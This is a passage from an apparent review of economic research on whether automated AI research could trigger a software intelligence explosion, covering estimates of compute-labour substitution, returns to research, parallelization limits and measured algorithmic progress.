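Barnett shared Erdil's doubts about research-led growth but expected economic growth to pass 5% a year about 20 to 25 years sooner than Erdil did. In the podcast, they attributed much of this gap to their disagreement over how many abilities AI still lacked and how easily it would acquire them.

Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered complex games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning by the middle of the decade. If only three or four such areas were left, the same pace would bring AI to human level in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that training compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude over the course of these advances. He expected it to grow by only a little more than three orders of magnitude by 2030, which might be enough for one more advance, and more slowly after that. He also expected the list of missing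 abilities to grow, because each time AI acquired an ability that people had thought decisive, another turned out to be missing.

Erdil worried most about agency, by which he meant the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in a Pokémon game, but got stuck there for days when it played. In another test, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, paying for each file it opened. The instructions said that if a file was empty, all the files with lower numbers were empty too, so only the last file could contain the password. Even reasoning models opened files at random. Erdil saw no trend in agency steep enough to extrapolate.

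Barnett accepted nearly all of these examples but expected developers to fix such failures within a few years. He thought the crux was transfer learning, or how far training on one kind of task helps with others. Language models had transferred their knowledge to new situations far better than he had once expected. If this continued, a modest amount of data on how people do their jobs might be enough to get reinforcement learning started. Erdil agreed that about a trillion words of such data would very probably turn existing models into capable agents, but nobody had the data or knew what it would cost to produce.

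Events in 2026 supported Barnett on this point. Erdil had guessed that the next ability AI gained would probably be something other than agency, such as handling long documents. But Epoch AI reported in May that demand for the leading models had grown explosively that year, particularly for coding and agentic tasks. This is a reason to think AI will be able to do research sooner than Erdil expected. It is weaker evidence about how quickly software would then improve on a fixed number of chips, where the two largely agreed. Like Erdil, Barnett thought that much of software progress depends on being able to run experiments.

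## Can research labour replace experiments? The first data (July 2025)

Until mid-2025, the best evidence on whether researchers could make up for a lack of experiments came from factories. That July, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale published the first estimate based on AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they examined how the companies changed their mix of staff and chips as the prices of both changed. They got very different answers depending on whether they measured experiments by the amount of compute or by the number of experiments close to the scale of a frontier model.

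### Inferring the elasticity from what companies buy

Their method assumes that a company always chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, the company should buy more compute per employee. How much more depends on how well compute can replace people. With the CES function, the relationship is:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

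K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and p is the price of compute.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years listed in the paper add up to 25. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate most of the figures:

- **Staff:** headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from other employees.
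- **Pay:** financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise job postings, news reports and salary websites.
- **Price of compute:** what each company's cloud provider charged to rent the chips it was probably using, per operation.
- **Research compute:** one third of the compute used to train the models that the company released that year, as estimated by Epoch AI. The one-third ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

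With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for their uncertainty about the data. At this elasticity, compute per employee rises about sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

### Two interpretations of the same purchases

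The other version of the model uses the number of near-frontier experiments, the input that Davidson had suggested in reply to Greenblatt. Whitfill and Wu define it as:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is the number of useful experiments a company can run with the compute of one full-scale training run. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale are informative enough, x is 1,000.

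This version estimated the elasticity σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty about the data is included. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in a fixed proportion, like pilots and planes, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

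The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth, but frontier training runs become 100 times larger. An experiment at a fixed fraction of full scale then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that pay stays the same and the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If research depends on raw compute, the company is buying much more of it as it gets cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace staff. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, the company is spending more on them even though they have become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

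### What the elasticity implies for an explosion

To see what each answer would mean, Whitfill and Wu put both inputs into the Jones equation. They assumed that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of compute is fixed:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA<sup>−β</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

F is the CES combination of research compute, K, and research labour, L. The number of AI researchers a company can run rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, so L eventually does too. There are three cases:

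- **σ below 1:** F approaches a ceiling set by the fixed compute. Progress then slows as A rises, unless β is negative, which would mean that improvements get easier to find. But in that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.
- **σ equal to 1:** F grows in proportion to A<sup>1−γ</sup>, where γ is compute's share of research spending. Progress accelerates if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1/(1 − γ). If compute accounts for two thirds of spending, *r* has to be above 3.
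- **σ above 1:** F eventually grows in proportion to A, so the fixed compute no longer holds it back. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, as in the simple model without experiments.

Of the five central estimates of *r* from 2024, four are above 1 but only the one for SAT solvers is above 3.

These conditions determine whether progress can keep accelerating indefinitely, so they exaggerate the difference between values just below and just above 1. At σ = 0.89 with equal weights, research could run about 300 times as fast as today before reaching the CES ceiling, which is more than enough for an explosion in practice, while at σ = 0 it could not run any faster than today.

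The conditions also assume that better software provides more AI researchers but does not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it did both, as Davidson argued, the elasticity would matter much less. In the near-frontier version, a company could get both benefits only by pausing work on making its models more capable and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments.

### How far to trust the two estimates

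Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions. The errors in brackets include their uncertainty about the data:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
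| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but the finding that labour and raw compute are substitutes is fragile. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. With the different compute price, it falls slightly below 1.

If compute got cheaper faster than the main estimate assumes, the same purchases imply a weaker response to price, and so a lower σ. The estimate uses the rental price of chips, which doesn't include any savings from better software. If better software does make experiments cheaper, as some believers in an explosion argue, the true σ is below 2.58, although σ would then also matter less.

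Errors in pay have a similar effect. For the years without financial statements, the study assumes that salary is 40% of total pay. If the value of employees' shares grew faster than their salaries, true pay rose more than the study's figures and its estimate of σ is too high. Pay may also be a poor measure of what a researcher contributes. A company that can't hire and train people quickly enough may keep buying chips even if one more researcher would be worth far more than their salary. Its compute per employee would then rise regardless of how well compute and researchers can replace each other.

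The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The estimate in effect depends only on staff numbers, and it came out near zero because, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about as many employees when pay was high relative to the price of compute as when it was low.

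An elasticity of zero doesn't fit those staff numbers. It would mean that each experiment needs a fixed number of employees, so companies whose number of experiments never changed would not have hired anyone, yet they hired rapidly. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose fourfold relative to pay, σ would be about 0.66 in the same model. If the cost rose only twofold, σ would be about 1.3. So even if near-frontier experiments are the right input, the study is weak evidence that labour can't replace experiments at all.

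Whitfill and Wu gave one statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test is less informative than it seems, because they had calculated research compute from training compute. Adding training compute would then change the result even if the raw-compute version were correct, unless that version fitted the data perfectly.

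### How laboratories divide their compute

The one-third ratio was also far from what other evidence suggests for OpenAI. Documents the company shared with investors listed 2024 spending of $3 billion on "training" compute and $1 billion on "research" compute, with the research figure spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, which gives a total of about $5 billion for research and development in 2024. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced the released models.

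Those runs cost only about $500 million, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The middle of Epoch AI's ranges suggests that GPT-4.5 alone accounted for roughly $400 million. The other 90% of the $5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. Much of what OpenAI calls "training" must therefore be something other than final runs, but nobody outside the company knows exactly what the term covers.

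Whitfill and Wu applied the one-third ratio to the compute of released models. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, which is 27 times the ratio in the study. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error doesn't affect either estimate of σ. But if the share of compute that companies devote to experiments has gradually changed, both estimates could be wrong.

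Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar figures when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated that final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax, so the split seems to vary fairly little with a company's size. This gives some support for using one ratio for all companies, but does not show whether the ratio has changed over time.

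The split is in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Heavy spending on experiments also doesn't prove that labour can't replace them, because a lab would spend just as heavily if chips were a cheap alternative to hiring more researchers.

### What researchers expect

Another approach is to ask researchers how much a change in compute would affect their work. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would make progress with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed, and the range was 0.2 to 1. With ten times as much compute, the median was only 1.18 times their current speed. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median speed-up from ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2.

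Losing compute would hurt the six researchers more than gaining it would help, as expected if labour and compute are complements. Fitting the CES function to their two median answers gives an elasticity of about 0.63, close to the estimate for manufacturing. But compute has a weight of only about 0.12, so the ceiling with unlimited labour is about 38 times today's pace instead of 5. Six guesses can't support a precise figure, but a low elasticity can still allow a large speed-up if compute has a small weight.

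Researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute than these six do. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow those companies' progress to 0.4 times its current speed, and a thirtieth would slow it to 0.22 times. Researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. By this reasoning, they would make progress about seven times as fast as today (30 × 0.22).

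Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast as people, which would increase research labour 900-fold. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Even so, the researchers thought AI might progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

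With equal weights, the CES function gives a 4.5-fold speed-up for this much labour at an elasticity of 0.7, and a 30-fold speed-up at an elasticity of 1. The researchers' answers therefore fit a wide range of elasticities below 1, but not zero. The researchers assumed that compute would keep growing at its usual rate, so their answers don't directly forecast a software explosion.

They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One expected three years' worth of progress within about four months but ten years' worth to take three or four years, so the average speed-up would fall from tenfold to about threefold. Another expected the average speed-up to increase over time, with three years' worth of progress taking a year and ten years' worth taking one or two years.

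### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The five researchers gave very different estimates of how much a company could gain by running its experiments at the smallest useful scale. Two put the gain at 20% or less, while another thought experiments would go ten times as fast. Small experiments need little compute, and are often limited mainly by the time researchers need to write the code. An automated company could therefore run many more of them on the same chips.

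Such experiments can mislead a company because some ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, as Paino warned, while others work only at large scale. One researcher interviewed by Forethought suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tested it only on the small models might have abandoned it. Epoch AI's newsletter has argued that the most important advances in algorithms depend on compute in this way.

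But researchers don't always need large experiments to find ideas that matter at large scale. The developers of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it in 2017 with training runs of about 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 was about five million times bigger. Even when an idea's benefits change with scale, researchers can sometimes predict them by measuring them at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend.

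In the near-frontier model, better extrapolation means a higher x. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x does not affect their conclusions. If AI researchers kept finding ways to learn the same amount from smaller experiments, x would rise and the company could run more useful experiments on the same chips. If x rose as fast as software efficiency, compute would no longer prevent an explosion, and the outcome would again depend on whether *r* was above 1. This could not continue forever. A company that already tests ideas at a thousandth of full scale could run about 5,000 times as many experiments by shrinking them to the size of the 2017 transformer runs.

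A company could also choose its experiments better. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an updated forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, automating coding helps less and less as experiment compute runs short. In its fastest scenarios, AI gets past this limit through better "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning more from each. Lifland adds that a company with plentiful AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need less compute, a possibility the model leaves out.

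More than a year after the study, nobody had settled which version of the model is more accurate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to. Even the conditional conclusion is stronger than the data justify, given how the near-frontier estimate was constructed. In October 2026, Tadepalli also left the role of experiment compute to future research.

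Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which lists how labs divide their research spending as one of the biggest unknowns. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report what they spend on human researchers, on compute for experiments and on running AI researchers. Several years of these figures would replace the assumed one-third ratio and show whether the number of large experiments has stayed constant.

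## New estimates of the returns, corrected for compute (late 2025)

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion depend on the returns to research, *r*, as well as on the elasticity of substitution. The 2024 estimates of *r* covered chess engines, computer vision and other software, but not language models. In late 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models with two methods. Counting research papers gave about 1.9, while using data from OpenAI gave about 0.96. They also calculated that a fixed stock of compute would reduce all their estimates to about a third of their value, which puts every central estimate below 1.

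### Counting papers again

For the first method, Ho and Whitfill kept the Bayesian approach of the 2024 paper. They took existing estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance had fallen, and compared them with the growth in the number of papers on each subject. Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues quote the results:

| Field | *r* in the 2024 paper (90% interval) | *r* in late 2025 (90% interval) |
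|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | about 1.2 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | not estimated | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |

Taken alone, the estimate for language models supports an explosion, since its whole interval is above 1. But the three intervals overlap too much to show whether language models respond better to research than computer vision does.

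The method also produces exponents that are hard to believe. Chan and colleagues' average λ across the three fields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill criticised earlier estimates for the same problem.

### OpenAI's staff and compute

Much of the work at an AI company consists of training models, which a count of papers doesn't measure directly. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated research input from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, the Jones equation reduces to a ratio of growth rates:

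*r* = g<sub>A</sub> / (εg<sub>K</sub> + (1 − ε)g<sub>L</sub>)

The ratio is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research input. The growth of research input is a weighted average of the growth of compute and the growth of staff, where ε is the weight on compute.

| Quantity | Value | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, g<sub>A</sub> | 1.1 | 3.0-fold | Estimates for language models |
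| Compute, g<sub>K</sub> | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute |
| Staff, g<sub>L</sub> | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Weight of compute, ε | 0.67 | | Compute's share of research spending |

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means efficiency grows by a factor of e<sup>1.1</sup>, or about 3, each year. Research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96.

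The estimate based on OpenAI's research input is about half the estimate based on the number of papers. If both use roughly the same rate of software progress, the number of papers must have grown about half as fast as OpenAI's research input.

The weight given to compute is based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which shows $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. On those figures, compute's share is 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, included stock in their pay and used a broader definition of research spending. They settled on the average of the two, about 67%.

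The compute figure measures spending, but chips also became cheaper. If each dollar bought about 30% more compute every year, OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of nearly 1.6 a year, and the returns would be about 0.83 instead of 0.96.

### Holding compute fixed

These returns describe what happens when staff and compute grow together. In a software explosion only the AI workforce would grow. To correct for this, Ho and Whitfill used the Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with an elasticity of exactly 1:

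F = K<sup>ε</sup>L<sup>1−ε</sup>

With K fixed and ε at two thirds, doubling the workforce raises research input, F, by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or 26%, so doubling research input takes three doublings of the workforce. The threshold of 1 should therefore be compared with (1 − ε)*r*, which is about 0.32 for the OpenAI estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives an equivalent condition for an elasticity of 1.

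The estimates from papers fall to about 0.4 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and to 0.63 for language models. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, is still above the threshold. Changing the weight of compute makes little difference to the conclusion. The OpenAI figure is 0.40 with a compute share of 59% and 0.23 with a share of 75%.

The assumption about experiments matters far more. If the elasticity is below 1, no value of *r* would produce lasting acceleration. If it is above 1, or if experiments become cheaper as fast as AI researchers do, the uncorrected figures apply. Dividing by three is a compromise between these possibilities, which Ho and Whitfill present as a baseline case.

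Returns of 0.32 rule out lasting acceleration but still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times as much research labour overnight, which raises its research input tenfold. If progress is proportional to research input (λ = 1), software at first improves ten times as fast as before. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.6 times as long as the last, and progress is back to its old pace after 14 months. By then software is 25 times as efficient, a gain that would normally have taken about three years. With the λ of 0.39 from the chess data, software would at first improve only 2.5 times as fast.

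### If software improves tenfold a year

The rate of 1.1 for software progress may be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of the returns leave out gains made after pre-training, as well as better tools built around the models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's later guess was about tenfold a year. Using that guess and the ends of its 80% interval in the same formula, with OpenAI's inputs unchanged, gives:

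| Software progress per year | *r* | With compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Threefold (Ho and Whitfill's figure) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Tenfold (Ho's later guess) | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Fiftyfold | 3.4 | 1.13 |

If software improves tenfold a year, the uncorrected returns are far above the threshold for lasting acceleration, but the corrected returns are below it. With the correction, reaching the threshold would require software to improve about 32-fold a year, which is very fast but within Ho's interval.

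At tenfold progress, a small change in the assumption about experiments would reverse the result. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of software efficiency also cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by more than about 16%. At threefold progress, it would not accelerate even if the compute needed for an experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, because the uncorrected returns are slightly below 1.

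The burst would also be much larger. With the same thousandfold increase in labour, software would become about 13,000 times as efficient in the first year, roughly four years of ordinary progress. That is not far short of the five orders of magnitude that Ho doubts software could gain in a single year. Progress would return to its old pace after a little over two years, with software a million times as efficient as at the start. So with corrected returns below 1, there could still be what many people would call an explosion, provided that so much extra labour is useful and software can improve that much.

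### What the ratio leaves out

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the OpenAI calculation, like the count of papers, misses research done elsewhere, which probably makes the estimated returns too low. For example, if total input, including academic work, had grown at 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, the OpenAI figure would be about 1.4 before the compute correction and 0.46 after it. This upward adjustment should be smaller if academic ideas are less useful to the companies, which they may be because nobody knows whether an idea works at the scale of a frontier model until someone tries it there.

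The OpenAI calculation also depends on the assumption that software has improved at a constant rate. It divides the growth of output by the growth of input, the method that overstated the returns for Stockfish almost threefold. Under the Jones equation, this ratio overstates the returns when progress is slowing and understates them when it is speeding up. If reasoning models accelerated software progress, as Ho and Whitfill think possible, the true returns are higher than 0.96.

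The error is probably smaller for language models than it was for chess, because research input has grown much faster. When input grows steadily, the time that software takes to double in efficiency approaches a steady value. Under the equation, half of the remaining gap to that value would close in roughly eight years in the chess data. With OpenAI's inputs, it would close in about seven months if λ is 1, or a year and a half if λ is 0.39. Three years of data are therefore enough for the ratio to be informative, if the equation is right and the rates are accurate.

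### How many researchers can work at once

The Jones equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although automation could multiply research labour far faster than anyone has observed. An appendix to Ho and Whitfill's post describes a possible remedy by Philip Trammell, who is now Epoch AI's head of economics. Trammell combines research input and the current quality of software as complements in a CES function, so a sudden increase in researchers has only a limited effect until the software improves. But Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate.

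Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. While a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough.

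Trammell calls the means of coordinating research labour "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make good use of more compute. In the model, either research labour or the ability to coordinate it limits progress, whichever is scarcer. Trammell thinks labour has usually been scarcer, but that this could change if automation made labour grow extremely fast.

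There are three possible outcomes once AI does all the research and *r* is above 1:

- If coordination improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models are right and progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still fast enough, progress explodes later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

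In a simple version of the model, better software raises the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Nobody has measured how fast that number rises. For the rise to be "fast enough," it would have to exceed 44% with each doubling of software efficiency, using the estimate of 1.89 for language models and ignoring any shortage of compute. With the estimate of 1.26 for computer vision, the threshold is 73%.

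Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't run entirely in parallel. First, some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows.

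AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with all the information the others have, and all of them can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large, one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of today's AIs tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

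The model makes high estimates of *r* weaker evidence for an explosion, but low estimates are still just as strong evidence against one. If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, better coordination alone can't make progress explode. Trammell still thinks that automating research in general will probably produce a technological explosion. He argues only that the usual evidence for one, especially for its timing, is incomplete.

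### More researchers or better ones

Counting AI researchers is also a poor measure of how good they are. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, therefore published a model in October 2026 that replaces the single measure of software quality with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

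The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the value used in GATE. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most about 370 times what human researchers alone could produce. Greater capability raises this ceiling. But if efficiency never improved, a fixed number of chips would run a fixed amount of AI labour, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. An explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency each to improve fast enough.

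Each condition has its own returns, which again must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. The 0.92 estimate pools four sources. The one closest to the quantity in the model is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science exam.

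Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability.

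| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

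The model only partly represents smarter AI. Within any one task, it treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model may understate the effect of superhuman judgement. The model also assumes that AI can never do every task, and it relies on a large extrapolation from METR's test tasks to the work of an AI company.

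The model's most important omission for the dispute about fixed chips is experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill's correction gives a rough idea of the effect of including it. Replacing the growth of staff with their figure for the growth of research input, 1.15, lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80 and the capability returns to about 2.6. If experiment compute is then held fixed and given a weight of two thirds, the returns fall to about 0.27 and 0.86, and both conditions would fail on the central estimates. The simulations therefore don't contradict the sceptics at Epoch AI, whose main argument is about experiment compute.

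### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data will add little and experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose one to measure how much the elasticity and the weight of compute matter in practice. The organisers would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improved the software. Random assignment would remove a problem with company data, in which the most successful laboratories tend to have both the best researchers and the most chips.

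Such an experiment could test their own correction. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a weight of two thirds on compute, researchers with a tenth of their usual compute should make progress at about 22% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for the leading companies, which would imply a weight of 0.4. The corrected returns would then be 0.64 if software improves threefold a year, and 1.3 if it improves tenfold. A result near 40% would make an explosion considerably more plausible, at least if Ho's later guess is right.

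They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can find improvements without much compute. But a full test requires a frontier-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford.

Another set of experiments would measure the effects of better algorithms and better data separately. Past studies compared published models that differed in both, but an experimenter could change one and hold the other fixed. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most progress came from data. But they add that AI might improve the data too, by filtering it, writing new problems or building environments for reinforcement learning.

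To measure the limits on working in parallel, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with less compute. Each group would have the same fixed amount of time, which separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once. Trammell also suggests examining whether past improvements to NanoGPT depend on each other. Those that do probably had to come in sequence, while researchers could have found independent ones at the same time.

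Researchers have begun to study the question of scale. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations to see how the gains changed with compute. In July 2026, the experiment on compute budgets was still only a proposal, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggested a similar one inside AI companies. Trammell wrote that month that hardly anyone had studied how quickly the limits on parallel research could rise.

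## Software gains that appear only at large scale (November 2025 to early 2026)

Every estimate of the returns to research depends on how fast software has been improving. In early 2026, Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that some of the main estimates use too low a rate, and that correcting this makes a software explosion seem more likely. But Ho also argued that the estimates include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. Those gains would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

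### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers measure software progress using models whose training compute, release date and performance they roughly know. One method is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Few models qualify for any given level, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244-million-fold a year.

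The other method is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date across all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the equation's assumptions. One of these, which Whitfill criticised, is that all labs have equally good software at any given time.

Ho's literature survey includes a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others, which Tadepalli says covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It also includes a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, another by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote.

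| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Rosetta Stone, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Rosetta Stone, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study counts only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The others include some of the gains from post-training, which turns that model into a useful assistant or reasoner. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that, on difficult science and mathematics exams, the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. But companies publish so little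 about the compute they use for post-training that nobody can calculate a reliable trend.

Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho admits this judgement might change from one day to the next. Developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so the measured rate may be somewhat higher than the real one. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a similar spread of published estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

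Neither method is good at separating better software from larger scale. The equations usually assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Direct comparisons could test this assumption, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that there are too few suitable models at different scales.

### The transformer and the LSTM

If software became ten times as efficient every year, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has a more elaborate design, but the models seem to have changed so little that Ho finds it hard to see how the differences could add up to a gain that large.

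Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They started from the 2024 study's estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components one at a time with older or alternative versions, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

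Most of the improvements were small. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency 1.44-fold, a newer activation function 1.17-fold, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05-fold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes gives a predicted 3.4-fold improvement, but making all four together improved efficiency only 1.33-fold.

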